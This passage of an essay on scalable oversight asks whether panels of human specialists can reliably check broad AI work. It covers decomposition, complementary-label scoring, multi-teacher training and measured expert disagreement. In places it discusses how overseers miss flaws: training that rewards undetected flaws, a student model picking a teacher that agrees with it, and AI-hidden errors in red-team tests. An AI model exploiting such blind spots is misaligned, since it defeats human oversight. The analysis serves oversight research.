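Suppose a system's early plans contain 1,000 flaws, of which specialists catch 900. Training on their judgements removes nine-tenths of the kinds they catch and none of the kinds they miss. The next batch of plans then contains 90 flaws that they catch and 100 that they miss. The specialists are as good as before, but they now catch only 90 of 190 flaws, or 47%. The plans have improved a lot, but someone who sees 90 flaws caught and still assumes a 90% catch rate will conclude that about ten remain, instead of 100. If the flaws that specialists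 miss also make a plan more attractive, for example by making it look cheaper, training will reward those flaws and their number will rise.

The formula $1-p^m$ is therefore of little use for these flaws unless someone measures $p$ on flaws of the right kind. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would do part of this, in which a red team has an AI hide errors in a body of research and a second team tries to find them with AI help. A panel could run the same exercise on itself with implant plans. The catch rate would still overstate how well the panel catches any kind of flaw that the red team didn't think of.

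### Clean division and sound wholes

The argument that a panel is enough depends mostly on two premises: that the work divides cleanly among specialists, and that sound parts make a sound whole. More time, more specialists and better tests can fix many of the weaknesses discussed so far, but they help much less if either premise is false.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes dividing a task until each piece can be checked by an available method, such as a formal proof or an automated test. An engineer can do this for much of the implant's software. It is harder to do for whether the coating will prevent clots for ten years, because however that question is divided, no one can settle the pieces this month. Decomposition can still help if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, though Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true in their own field.

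Recent experiments suggest that whether a panel is enough depends on the task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had a model split questions into subtasks and pass the ones it was unsure of to people. This raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on fact-finding questions, 25 on questions about long texts and 18 on very hard academic questions, but added nothing on three tests of spotting deception. The whole comparison used only 191 questions, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain. Xu and colleagues suspect that on the deception tests the model divided up the subject matter of a conversation instead of the question of whether the AI in it was being deceptive. This explanation is plausible, because when work is divided by topic, nobody is assigned to look for a problem that runs through all the topics.

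Who divides the work also matters. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested a similar method on safety-related tasks, taking the majority or most common answer of three people as the human verdict. Overall accuracy was 64.5% with subtasks and 62.5% without, but on the questions the AI had got wrong, it was 22% with subtasks and 36% without. On one dataset the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers. The comparison wasn't controlled, and the raters were online workers, not specialists. Still, the result is a reason for panel members to form their own view of a step before they see the system's, and to decide for themselves what the steps are.

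Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, trust specialists to judge work within their own fields. They doubt that this is enough for future work that spans many fields, and they see dividing a problem into parts as a method for tasks that are easy to divide. For other tasks, a panel would need another way to use its members' knowledge.

If every step of a mathematical proof is sound, the whole proof is sound, because each step follows with certainty from the ones before it. In most other work, each step is only probable. If a conclusion needs ten independent steps and each is 95% likely to be right, all ten are right only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), even though a specialist might reasonably have approved every one. The steps may also not be independent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give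 evidence that an AI is safe, but all assume the same theory of how such systems behave. Each paper's stated uncertainty could be correct, and anyone who counted the papers as ten separate pieces of evidence would still be badly overconfident.

One might answer that fitting the parts together is just another step, which the panel should also check. Ought did this by asking some judges whether the main claim would be true if all the subclaims were. In one case, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film made political statements, that it criticised Chinese communism, that its reception was politically charged, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Judges accepted the claim. In fact, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the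 subclaims ruled this out.

Anyone who had read the review could have corrected that mistake. Nobody is in that position with the implant, because a panel that covers every field has one specialist for the coating and another for the software, but none for the step that joins them.

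## What can specialists say about a question that none of them can answer?

A specialist who can't tell which answer is right may still be able to rule one out. A cardiologist who examines a breathless patient might not know what the disease is but be sure that it isn't heart failure. Yin and colleagues use these judgments to score AI systems, in a method they call partitioned human supervision. They designed it for questions that draw on so many fields that no single expert can find or check the answer.

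A verdict of this kind is a complementary label, which marks an answer as wrong without identifying the right one.

1. Write each question as a multiple choice with $K$ options, each from a different field, and recruit one specialist per option. For the breathless patient, the options might be heart failure, lung fibrosis, anaemia and kidney failure, so $K = 4$.
2. Let the AI system choose an option.
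3. Pick one of the specialists at random and ask whether the answer is the option from their field.
4. If the specialist says yes, the right answer is known. If the specialist says no, record the rejected option and whether the system avoided it.

The specialists judge the question and never see the system's answer, so the system has no opportunity to talk them into anything.

Routing is the obvious alternative to picking a specialist at random, which may seem wasteful. It means sending each question to the panel member whose field it falls in, so someone has to know the field first. For the breathless patient, the question is which field the problem falls in.

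### From rejections to a score

Let $A$ be the system's accuracy, and let $q$ be the share of rejections in which the system avoided the rejected option. When the system is right, it always avoids that option, because the option is wrong. When the system is wrong, it has chosen one of the $K-1$ wrong options, and a random rejection is equally likely to fall on any of them. The two therefore coincide one time in $K-1$, which gives

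$$1 - q = \frac{1-A}{K-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2).$$

Suppose each question has four options and the system avoids the one the specialists rejected 92% of the time. The specialists then catch an error in the other 8% of cases. Each error they catch represents three errors in total, so the system is wrong 24% of the time and its accuracy is $A = 3 \times 0.92 - 2 = 0.76$.

This works only if chance decides which wrong option the specialists reject. Suppose every question has one tempting wrong option, and the system picks it whenever it errs. If the specialists always reject the most absurd option, they never catch the system, so $q = 1$ and the system appears perfect. If they always reject the tempting one, then $q = 0.76$ and the formula gives an accuracy of 28%.

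People who can choose which option to reject favour some options over others. *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone labelling photos of meerkats, who will more often say "not a monkey" than "not a prairie dog" if monkeys are more familiar. *CLImage* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) found this in practice when online workers were shown an image with four random labels and asked for any one that was wrong. On one set of images the workers favoured "airplane" and "automobile", and on another "pizza" and "torch". Yin and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the specialist no choice of option.

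### What breadth costs

A rejection contains less information than a full answer, so a panel needs more of them. To estimate accuracy as precisely as $n_o$ full answers would, it needs

$$n_c = \left(1 + \frac{K-2}{A}\right) n_o$$

rejections. With four fields and an accuracy of 0.76, that is about 3.6 times as many, or 1,090 rejections in place of 300 full answers. With 16 fields and an accuracy of 0.2, it is 71 times as many, or 21,300.

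With 16 options, even a system that is always wrong avoids the rejected one 14 times out of 15. Accuracies from 0 to 100% therefore correspond to values of $q$ between 93.3% and 100%, so an error of one percentage point in $q$ becomes an error of 15 points in $A$.

The figure of 71 overstates the burden of breadth, though. It leaves out the specialists' yes answers, which come once in every $K$ questions on average and are worth much more than rejections. It is also calculated as if each question went to only one specialist. If everyone on a panel gets the same question, $K-1$ rejections leave a single option, which amounts to a full answer after at most $K$ judgements. The table gives the number of judgements needed to match one full answer, assuming the specialists make no mistakes.

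| Fields | System's accuracy | One specialist per question, rejections only | One specialist per question, rejections and confirmations | All specialists on the same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 3.6 | 2.2 | at most 4 |
| 16 | 76% | 19 | 9 | at most 16 |
| 16 | 20% | 71 | 13 | at most 16 |
| 40 | 76% | 51 | 23 | at most 40 |

The cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of fields. It rises much faster only if the panel relies solely on scattered rejections and the system is usually wrong, but a broad system should usually be right about questions within a single field. Forty specialists per question is still a lot, but a large company could afford it for its most important questions.

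Another advantage of asking everyone is that fifteen rejections of the same question settle it, while rejections scattered over many questions give only an average. A manufacturer that knows a system is right 76% of the time doesn't know whether it is right about this implant. Scattered rejections make more sense when a panel wants to compare two systems, or when the rejections already exist, for example in the notes of doctors who referred patients elsewhere.

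### Tests with simulated specialists

Yin and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks, mostly with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. A program took the place of human specialists, looking up the right answer and rejecting wrong options at random.

The next table shows results on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects; MedQA, which has questions from US medical licensing exams; and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. The figures after ± are standard deviations in percentage points. Each sample had 300 questions, or 120 for GPQA. The last column combines the estimate from full answers with the estimate from $K-1$ times as many rejections, giving more weight to the more precise one.

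| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy on the whole benchmark | Estimate from full answers | Estimate from as many rejections | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 78.0% | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 ± 1.8 |
| MedQA | 4 | 92.7% | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA | 4 | 59.5% | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 65.1 ± 3.3 |

The estimates from rejections are close on average but vary a lot, particularly with ten options. Their standard deviation across three runs on MMLU-Pro was more than 12 points.

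Two other datasets look more like a panel's work. In EDINET-Bench, the task is to identify which of 16 industries a Japanese financial report comes from, so each option could have its own industry analyst. With 496 reports, there were about 31 full answers and 465 rejections. The full answers gave an accuracy estimate of 19% with a standard deviation of 7 points. The rejections gave 11% with a standard deviation of 16 points, which is nearly useless. With 3,269 reports, the rejections gave 27 ± 6% and the full answers 22 ± 3%. In Medical Abstracts, where the task is to match a paper's abstract to a disease category, the two estimates were 69% and 70%, both with standard deviations of about one point.

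These experiments confirm that the formula works when its assumptions hold. The program was written to satisfy those assumptions, so the experiments provide no evidence about whether real cardiologists and analysts would satisfy them.

### Specialists who claim too much

A real specialist can make two kinds of mistake here: rejecting a case that belongs to their field, or claiming one that doesn't.

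Each wrong rejection can distort the accuracy estimate a lot, because the formula multiplies it by $K-1$. Workers in Wang and colleagues' experiment, who earned three cents for every ten images, rejected the right answer 3.9% of the time on a set with ten classes. A perfect system scored against those labels would appear to be only 65% accurate ($1 - 9 \times 0.039$). Wrong rejections also hurt training. One standard method for training an image classifier on complementary labels reached 64% accuracy with computer-generated labels but 35% with the workers' labels, and Wang and colleagues found that wrong labels were the main reason for such drops.

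The random yes-or-no question limits this damage, because a specialist can wrongly reject the right answer only when the case is from their own field, which happens one time in $K$. If specialists wrongly reject 5% of the cases from their own field, a perfect system's score falls to about 95%, however many fields there are.

Wrong claims are more worrying, and there is evidence that doctors make them. In *Medical errors as a result of specialization* (2003), 32 physicians from four branches of internal medicine each worked through four cases. They tended to "pull" cases towards their own specialty, thinking of more possible diagnoses within it than outside it and giving those diagnoses higher probabilities. *The gaps in specialists’ diagnoses*, an article in the Medical Journal of Australia, warns that each new specialist a patient sees may read too much into symptoms that could point to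 a serious condition in that specialty, partly for fear of missing a rare case.

With 16 fields, even a low rate of such claims would make many of the confirmations false. If specialists wrongly claim 5% of the cases outside their field, there are $15 \times 0.05 = 0.75$ wrong yeses for every correct one, so 43% of the confirmations are false.

Wrong claims can also make the system look better than it is. A specialist is most likely to claim a case that resembles their own field, and the system probably makes most of its errors on those same cases. In the example with four options and one tempting wrong answer, suppose the specialist for the tempting option wrongly claims half of the cases. The tempting option, where the system makes its errors, then receives too few rejections. As a result, $q$ rises from 0.92 to 0.952, and a system that is right 76% of the time appears to be right 86%.

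A cautious doctor might also prefer to answer "I can't rule it out", which the protocol doesn't allow. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be biased or unsure and point to existing methods for biased and noisy complementary labels. Those methods generally need some known right answers. For instance, *CAVA* (2026), which assesses the value of individual complementary labels, uses a small set of examples with known answers. A panel could get these from easier questions, but specialists may make different mistakes on the hard ones.

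### An answer that lies in two fields

The formula also assumes that exactly one option is right and that it belongs to exactly one field. Yin and colleagues suggest using the method to find bugs by asking the engineers responsible for each part of a product whether the fault is in their part. This can find many bugs, but it could not find the flaw in the implant plan.

Suppose that a year after surgery the implant's alerts come too late, and the five options for the cause are the five fields in the plan. The real cause is a mismatch between the stiffened coating and the software's factory settings. The materials scientist and the software engineer might both reject their own fields, because each one's part works as specified, and the other three specialists reject theirs too. Whichever option the system chose, a randomly selected rejection rules it out one time in five, so $q = 0.8$ and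 $A = 4 \times 0.8 - 3 = 0.2$. The formula therefore gives 20% accuracy on questions where every available answer is wrong.

If the materials scientist and the engineer both say yes instead, because each of their fields is part of the cause, all the rejections come from the other three specialists. None of those rejections contradicts a system that blames only the coating, so its accuracy estimated from rejections is 100%. The same answer can score 20% or 100%, depending on how two people interpret the question.

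A panel that asked only one specialist per question would not notice anything odd. If it asked all five, five rejections or two confirmations would at least show that the options were wrong. It could then add an option for each pair of fields, but that would make 15 options in total for five fields and 820 for forty. It would also need people who could judge the new options.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the multiple-choice format is a further limit. Someone has to write the options, and it isn't obvious what they would be for a plan hundreds of pages long.

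### Learning from rejections

Rejections can also help improve a system. Yin and colleagues used them with ADAS and AFlow, two programs in which a language model proposes designs for an AI agent, tests each design on sample questions and uses the scores to propose better ones. The scores normally come from an answer key. When the scores came from simulated rejections instead, the best designs reached 47% on GPQA, 88% on a set of mathematics questions and 69% on Medical Abstracts, and outperformed designs written by people. One successful design lists the medical principles in an abstract, then uses the list to classify it.

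The comparison is somewhat generous, because Yin and colleagues scored designs both by $q$ and by the $A$ calculated from it, and reported whichever did better. On GPQA, ADAS reached 47.2% with $q$ and 42.4% with $A$. They attribute the difference to $A$'s greater variance. But $A$ always rises with $q$, so the two scores rank any set of designs in the same order. The difference must come from how the search used the scores, or from chance, which is plausible with 458 test questions.

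A rejection gives less information when there are more options. Ruling out one option eliminates a quarter of the possibilities when there are four equally likely options, but only 1% when there are a hundred. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026), a follow-up on complementary labels that shares an author with the panel method, reports a partial remedy. Mai, Chiang and colleagues grouped similar images and gave each group a fixed set of four labels, from which an AI model picked a wrong one. This raised the trained classifier's accuracy from 6% to 46% on a set of images with 100 classes.

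This violates the accuracy formula's assumption that the choice is uniformly random. A deliberate bias can help training if the learning method accounts for it. These methods often estimate the bias from two to five correctly labelled examples per class, so a panel would again need some right answers.

### One student, several specialist teachers

A panel could also train a system directly, with each specialist supplying answers in their own field, and the system might become better than its teachers. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the experiments that made this idea prominent, in which Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on answers from the much weaker GPT-2 and got a model that outperformed GPT-2. The method is intended for cases where people are the weak teachers.

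Liu and Alahi's *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) replaced the single weak teacher with eight specialists. The task was to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in photos, and each specialist had learned 125 of them. The photos were unlabelled, so Liu and Alahi needed a way to decide which specialist to believe about each one. They first trained the stronger student on a generalist teacher's labels. Then, for each photo, they chose the specialist whose answer was closest to the student's own guess and trained the student on that answer. They discarded labels that differed too much from the student's predictions. The student recovered over 15% more of the gap between a weak teacher and a student trained on correct labels than it did with one generalist teacher.

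The weakness of this for oversight is that the student decides which teacher to listen to. That is harmless if its guesses about the field are mostly right. If it is confidently wrong, or has something to gain from a particular answer, it will listen to the teacher who agrees with it. The experiments covered only images, and Liu and Alahi say it is unclear whether the results extend to language.

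By 2026 AI companies were routinely combining specialist AI models in this way. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training twelve specialists and merging their skills into one student model. The student answers a prompt, and a specialist chosen for that prompt gives feedback on each word or part of a word. The specialists can be smaller than the student. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student with eight billion parameters learned from four specialists with four billion each. With the usual method, the student did worse than the relevant specialist on one of the four tasks, but a modified method avoided this.

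One field can also easily outweigh the others. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) reports that a student with several specialist teachers did no better than one taught by the best single specialist, and learned little of what the mathematics specialist knew. The feedback on following instructions varied several times as much as the feedback on mathematics, so it dominated the student's training. Scaling it down helped. A human panel could have the same problem if its lawyer gives extreme scores and its statistician gives moderate ones.

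In this kind of training, each prompt has only one teacher, which suits selecting a specialty but not combining several. If a prompt requires both cardiology and materials science, no teacher corrects how the student combines them.

Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that, at least for students that learn by a simple linear method, how often teachers agree is not generally enough to determine how much to trust each one. They construct two situations in which two teachers give exactly the same answers to the same questions, but the truth differs. The student learns best by giving the first teacher a weight of 5/8 and the second 3/8 in one situation, and the reverse in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can show which situation the student is in, so someone has to supply true answers. The number needed depends on how many teachers there are and how much is already known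 about their errors, and it doesn't grow with the size of the student.

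## How reliable are experts when they grade AI work?

Any panel depends on how well its members judge their own parts of the work. The examples so far mostly assumed, for convenience, that a specialist is 90% reliable. Since 2025, several projects have had professionals grade AI output and measured how often two of them agreed. They usually agreed in 70% to 80% of cases, but they would have agreed in at least half by chance alone.

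### Professionals comparing finished work

*GDPval* is OpenAI's test of how well AI models do professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, from nursing and law to film editing. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a slide deck.

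For 220 of the tasks, other people in the same occupation compared the professional's work with work by AI models. The graders saw the request, the files and the unlabelled results, then ranked the results and explained their ranking in writing. Some graders could probably guess which results came from an AI, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

In October 2025 the best model on *GDPval* was Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. A *GDPval* poster at ICLR 2026 reported about 74% for the leading model. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT‑5.5.

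Grading a model's product for the first time took 109 minutes on average, while a professional needed 404 minutes to do the task. This supports the premise that checking work is easier than doing it. But nobody planted known errors in the products, so the study can't show how many errors the graders missed. Each task also belonged to a single occupation, so no grader had to judge work that crossed fields.

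Two graders of the same product agreed 71% of the time. To see how serious GPT-5's failures were, Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate those of its products that had lost to the professional's. The experts judged the product catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, in about 3% of the new ratings, and unfit for use in another 26% or so. But in 23% of the ratings, they reversed the original verdict and judged the AI's product better than the professional's.

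GPT-5 lost comparisons mainly because graders objected to formatting errors, such as black squares in its PDF files. Prompting it to inspect its files before submitting them raised its win rate by five percentage points. A client would care about formatting, but a panel deciding whether an implant is safe should judge whether the plan is right separately from whether it looks professional. If graders give only an overall preference, a tidy document can make up for a weak argument.

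### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two cardiologists each review the same 100 implant plans and reject ten:

| | Second cardiologist approves | Second cardiologist rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First cardiologist approves | 82 | 8 |
| First cardiologist rejects | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 plans, which sounds good. But two people who each rejected a random ten without reading anything would agree on about $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of them. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ gets from chance agreement $p_e$ towards perfect agreement:

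$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11.$$

Kappa is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Here it is close to 0. In the table, one cardiologist rejects ten plans, and the other approves eight of them. If the first cardiologist is right about all ten, a manufacturer that hired only the second would have put eight bad plans into production.

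Patwardhan and colleagues didn't correct for chance agreement. They explain that kappa and similar statistics are less directly applicable to their scores, which were 1 if the grader preferred the AI's product, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie. But a weighted version of kappa can handle ordered scores like these. They measured agreement as one minus the absolute difference between two graders' scores, which averaged 0.71 for GDPval. Two graders who assigned scores at random, with the same frequencies as each other, would average at least 0.50. Kappa for GDPval is therefore at most $(0.71 - 0.50)/0.50 = 0.42$.

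Disagreement between graders also limits how accurate they can be. If two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them is wrong. Their average error rate must therefore be at least half their rate of disagreement, or about 15% if they disagree 29% of the time. It could be higher, because two graders can agree and both be wrong. Many GDPval comparisons may have no right answer, since two good reports can differ in style. In those cases the verdict depends partly on the grader's taste, which makes it a poor basis for deciding whether work is safe.

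Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most about the weaker models, whose products were easier to tell from a professional's. Chance explains some of this, because graders who nearly always prefer the human product will often agree even if they judge quality poorly. Products of similar quality are also harder to rank. People overseeing a broad system would therefore have to make the comparisons on which graders agree least.

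### Physicians with written criteria

A panel might do better if its members answered narrower questions. HealthBench, another OpenAI test, takes this approach to medical advice. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that it contains 5,000 health conversations and that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries. The physicians wrote criteria for a good response, such as whether it tells the user to seek emergency care. The model GPT-4.1 then grades responses using about 48,000 of these criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1's judgements matched doctors' about as well as doctors' matched each other's.

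To make that comparison, OpenAI had physicians apply some of the criteria themselves. Each physician saw a conversation, an AI response and one criterion, and marked whether the response met the criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Nearly every case had two graders, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

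The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance ($0.77^2 + 0.23^2 \approx 65\%$). That makes kappa about 0.36, slightly below the maximum for GDPval. Agreement was even weaker on failures, which matter most for oversight. When one physician said a response failed, the other agreed only about half the time. In 100 typical cases, each physician marks 23 as failures, and they disagree about 22 or 23 cases, roughly half in each direction, so both mark the same response as a failure in only about 12 cases.

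Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Replacing a few unusually harsh physicians on a panel would therefore do little to reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no effect of grading within one's own specialty, but they could easily have missed one because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded.

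Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases where the conversation left out relevant context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13% where nothing was uncertain. The rate was also 13% where the only uncertainty was medical, meaning that the answer wasn't clear even to experts with all the facts. A panel can ask for missing facts before it votes, but this probably wouldn't reduce disagreement much, because missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement and most of the rest remains unexplained.

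Some of the rest may come from individual experts grading inconsistently. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. On slides showing atypia, a borderline condition in which cells look abnormal but not cancerous, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much this inconsistency contributes there.

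OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It covers consultations, documentation and medical research, according to Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports that at least three physicians adjudicated every example over three phases of review. Repeated review probably removes many careless mistakes. But when physicians settle on a verdict together, their agreement isn't evidence that any of them would have reached it alone.

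The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 outscored doctors on this test, even though the doctors had unlimited time and web access. That seems bad for coverage, but physicians helped set the standard by which the model's answers beat the doctors', so they may be able to recognise better work than they produce. A less encouraging explanation for the scores is that models write thorough answers and a checklist rewards thoroughness.

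### What two scientists notice in the same paper

A grader who applies someone else's criterion knows what to look for. Reviewing the implant plan is more like reviewing a scientific paper, where the reviewer has to find the problems first. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists judge the points that human and AI reviewers raised about papers in Nature-family journals.

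Two human reviewers of the same paper overlapped in only 3.4% of their points. This suggests that each reviewer finds only a small share of the valid points. It is a different problem from disagreement, because both reviewers may be right about everything they say. Suppose two reviewers each raise ten valid points about a plan and have one in common. The second reviewer found one-tenth of the first reviewer's points. If the second reviewer also found one-tenth of all the valid points, the plan has about 100, and the two have found 19 between them.

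That estimate assumes all the points are equally easy to notice and the reviewers search independently. Two reviewers with different interests will raise fewer of the same points, which makes the estimated total too high. Many of the missed points may also be minor. Even so, a panel whose members rarely raise the same point has little reason to think it has found most of the serious ones.

AI reviewers could help by raising points that humans miss. When an AI reviewer raised a point that no human had, the scientists judged it correct 81.8% of the time. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that a human group commented on, but made only 46% of the human group's specific criticisms. The AI reviewers also overlapped with each other on 20.9% of points, about six times as often as the humans did, so adding a second AI reviewer to a panel helps less than adding a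 second person. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* therefore recommends adding AI reviewers to a human panel instead of replacing the panel with them.

### When the right specialist is missing

The graders in all these studies worked in roughly the right field. GPQA, a 2023 set of 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, gives some idea of what happens when people work outside their field. Specialists wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a web search. Other specialists then tried them, as did people who had or were studying for doctorates in different fields.

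*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specialists answered 65% of questions correctly, or 74% after discounting questions whose flaws they recognised in retrospect. The outsiders got 34%, with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so on a scale from guessing to a perfect score, the outsiders got $(0.34 - 0.25)/0.75 = 12\%$ of the way and the specialists 53%.

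Being intelligent, well educated and used to scientific reasoning helped very little, so a panel that lacks a speciality is much more likely to miss a flaw. Suppose the implant plan has one flaw in each of its five fields, and each specialist catches the flaw in their own field 90% of the time. The panel catches all five with probability $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$. If the statistician stands in for the materials scientist and catches the coating flaw only 12% of the time, the probability falls to 8%.

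The 12% is a rough guess, because answering an exam question isn't the same as checking a plan. GPQA was designed to have questions that outsiders would fail, so the gap is probably smaller on more ordinary questions. The outsiders also had to start from nothing, while a panel member can read the system's reasoning. A clear explanation would help the statistician if it were right, but might be just as convincing if it were wrong.

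In 2026, a stand-in could also ask an AI model. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on the hardest 198 questions. (The specialists' 65% isn't comparable, because these 198 include only questions that both specialists who tried them had answered correctly.) With such a model, the statistician would do far better than the outsiders of 2023. But the panel would then be relying on one AI system's knowledge of materials science to check another, and the statistician couldn't tell when the two had made the same mistake.

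### Errors in the experts' own answers

Specialists on GPQA missed at least a quarter of the questions in their own fields, even after discounting the flawed ones. The scoring also counts the question writer as right whenever the writer and the specialist disagree. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a later and harder exam, shows how risky that can be. It collected expert-written questions meant to be too hard for the AI models of the time.

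FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, noticed that some of the official answers looked wrong. It used AI analysis and human experts to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions, and found that peer-reviewed evidence directly contradicted the answer or its reasoning in 29% of cases, give or take 3.7 percentage points.

Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam, ran its own check and reported an error rate of 18%. Phan and colleagues explain part of the difference in their revised paper. Several experts reviewed each of the health-related questions, and the disagreement rate was 18%. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the rate would have been 25%, which is close to FutureHouse's figure. So the estimate of how often the experts were wrong depends on how many experts review each question and how their votes are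 counted.

Some disputes depended on obscure facts. In one about what snakeflies eat, one side argued that nobody had ever found a snakefly in New Zealand, so there could be no record of one feeding on certain species there. According to the *Encyclopedia of Insects*, people introduced snakeflies to New Zealand around 1900, but the insects did not become established. A competent entomologist might not know this, and a quick review would probably not uncover it.

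The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes per question and did not have to verify the answer fully. FutureHouse later released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

FutureHouse blames the incentives behind the exam. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and the organisers keep only questions for which leading models fail to give the official answer. Suppose the models fail to give it on 95% of the questions where it is wrong and 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 submissions, the organisers then keep about 48 questions with wrong answers and 190 with right ones, so the share with wrong answers rises from 5% of submissions to about 20% of the exam.

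A panel could create the same problem for itself by testing the next AI system on the cases where the last one disagreed with the specialists. The specialists' mistakes would be heavily over-represented in those cases, so a system that was right every time would score poorly, and training on them would teach it to repeat the mistakes.

### The same papers, another committee

The comparisons so far have mostly been between individuals. Panels discuss their verdicts, which might remove much of the inconsistency. NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, tested this by sending some of its submissions to two committees.

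In 2014 the conference organisers randomly divided the reviewers into two committees and chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions for both to judge. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that each paper had at least three reviewers and a more senior researcher who oversaw them. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the 170 papers. Missing specialities are unlikely to explain much of the disagreement, because the organisers divided the senior researchers by hand to give both committees the necessary expertise.

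The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was several times larger. Each chosen paper received two sets of reviews, and its authors had to reply to each set separately (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). This time the committees disagreed about 23% of these papers.

The conference accepts only about a quarter of its submissions, so out of 100 papers, each committee accepts about 25. The two committees disagree on 23, which means each rejects 11 or 12 of the papers that the other accepts. Nearly half of the accepted papers would change if a different committee of equally qualified people chose them.

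| What the experts judged | Raw agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval: which product is better | 71% | at least 50% | at most 0.42 |
| HealthBench: does a response meet a criterion | 77.5% | 65% | 0.36 |
| NeurIPS 2014: accept or reject a paper | about 74% | about 62% | about 0.3 |
| NeurIPS 2021: accept or reject a paper | 77% | about 62% | about 0.4 |

The figures are similar even though the rows cover very different work and the NeurIPS rows compare whole committees. In each case, the experts' agreement was at most about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect.

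The disagreement among NeurIPS reviewers probably overstates the problem for a safety panel in one respect. A conference has to rank papers by importance and originality, on which reasonable people differ, and it rejects many papers that contain no mistakes. Whether an implant's alert comes too late is a more definite question. But a manufacturer could exploit inconsistency between panels by resubmitting a rejected plan to another panel. If each panel independently has a 20% chance of approving a bad plan, the probability that at least one of five panels approves it is $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$.

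### Hours per judgement

Collecting more verdicts can compensate for unreliable ones to the extent that the graders make different mistakes, but the grading time adds up quickly. At 109 minutes each, three graders spend 327 minutes on one GDPval product, about 80% of the time a professional would need to do the task by hand, and four graders would spend more time than the professional.

GPT-5 took around four and a half minutes per task, about 90 times faster than the professionals. A single copy working without a break would keep 24 graders busy, even if each piece of work were reviewed only once.

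Review also uses up most of the time that the model saves. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who lets GPT-5 try a task once, reviews the result and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. If $M$ is the model's time, $R$ the review time, $H$ the professional's time for the task and $w$ the chance that the model's product beats the professional's, the expected time is

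$$M + R + (1-w)H \approx 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes}.$$

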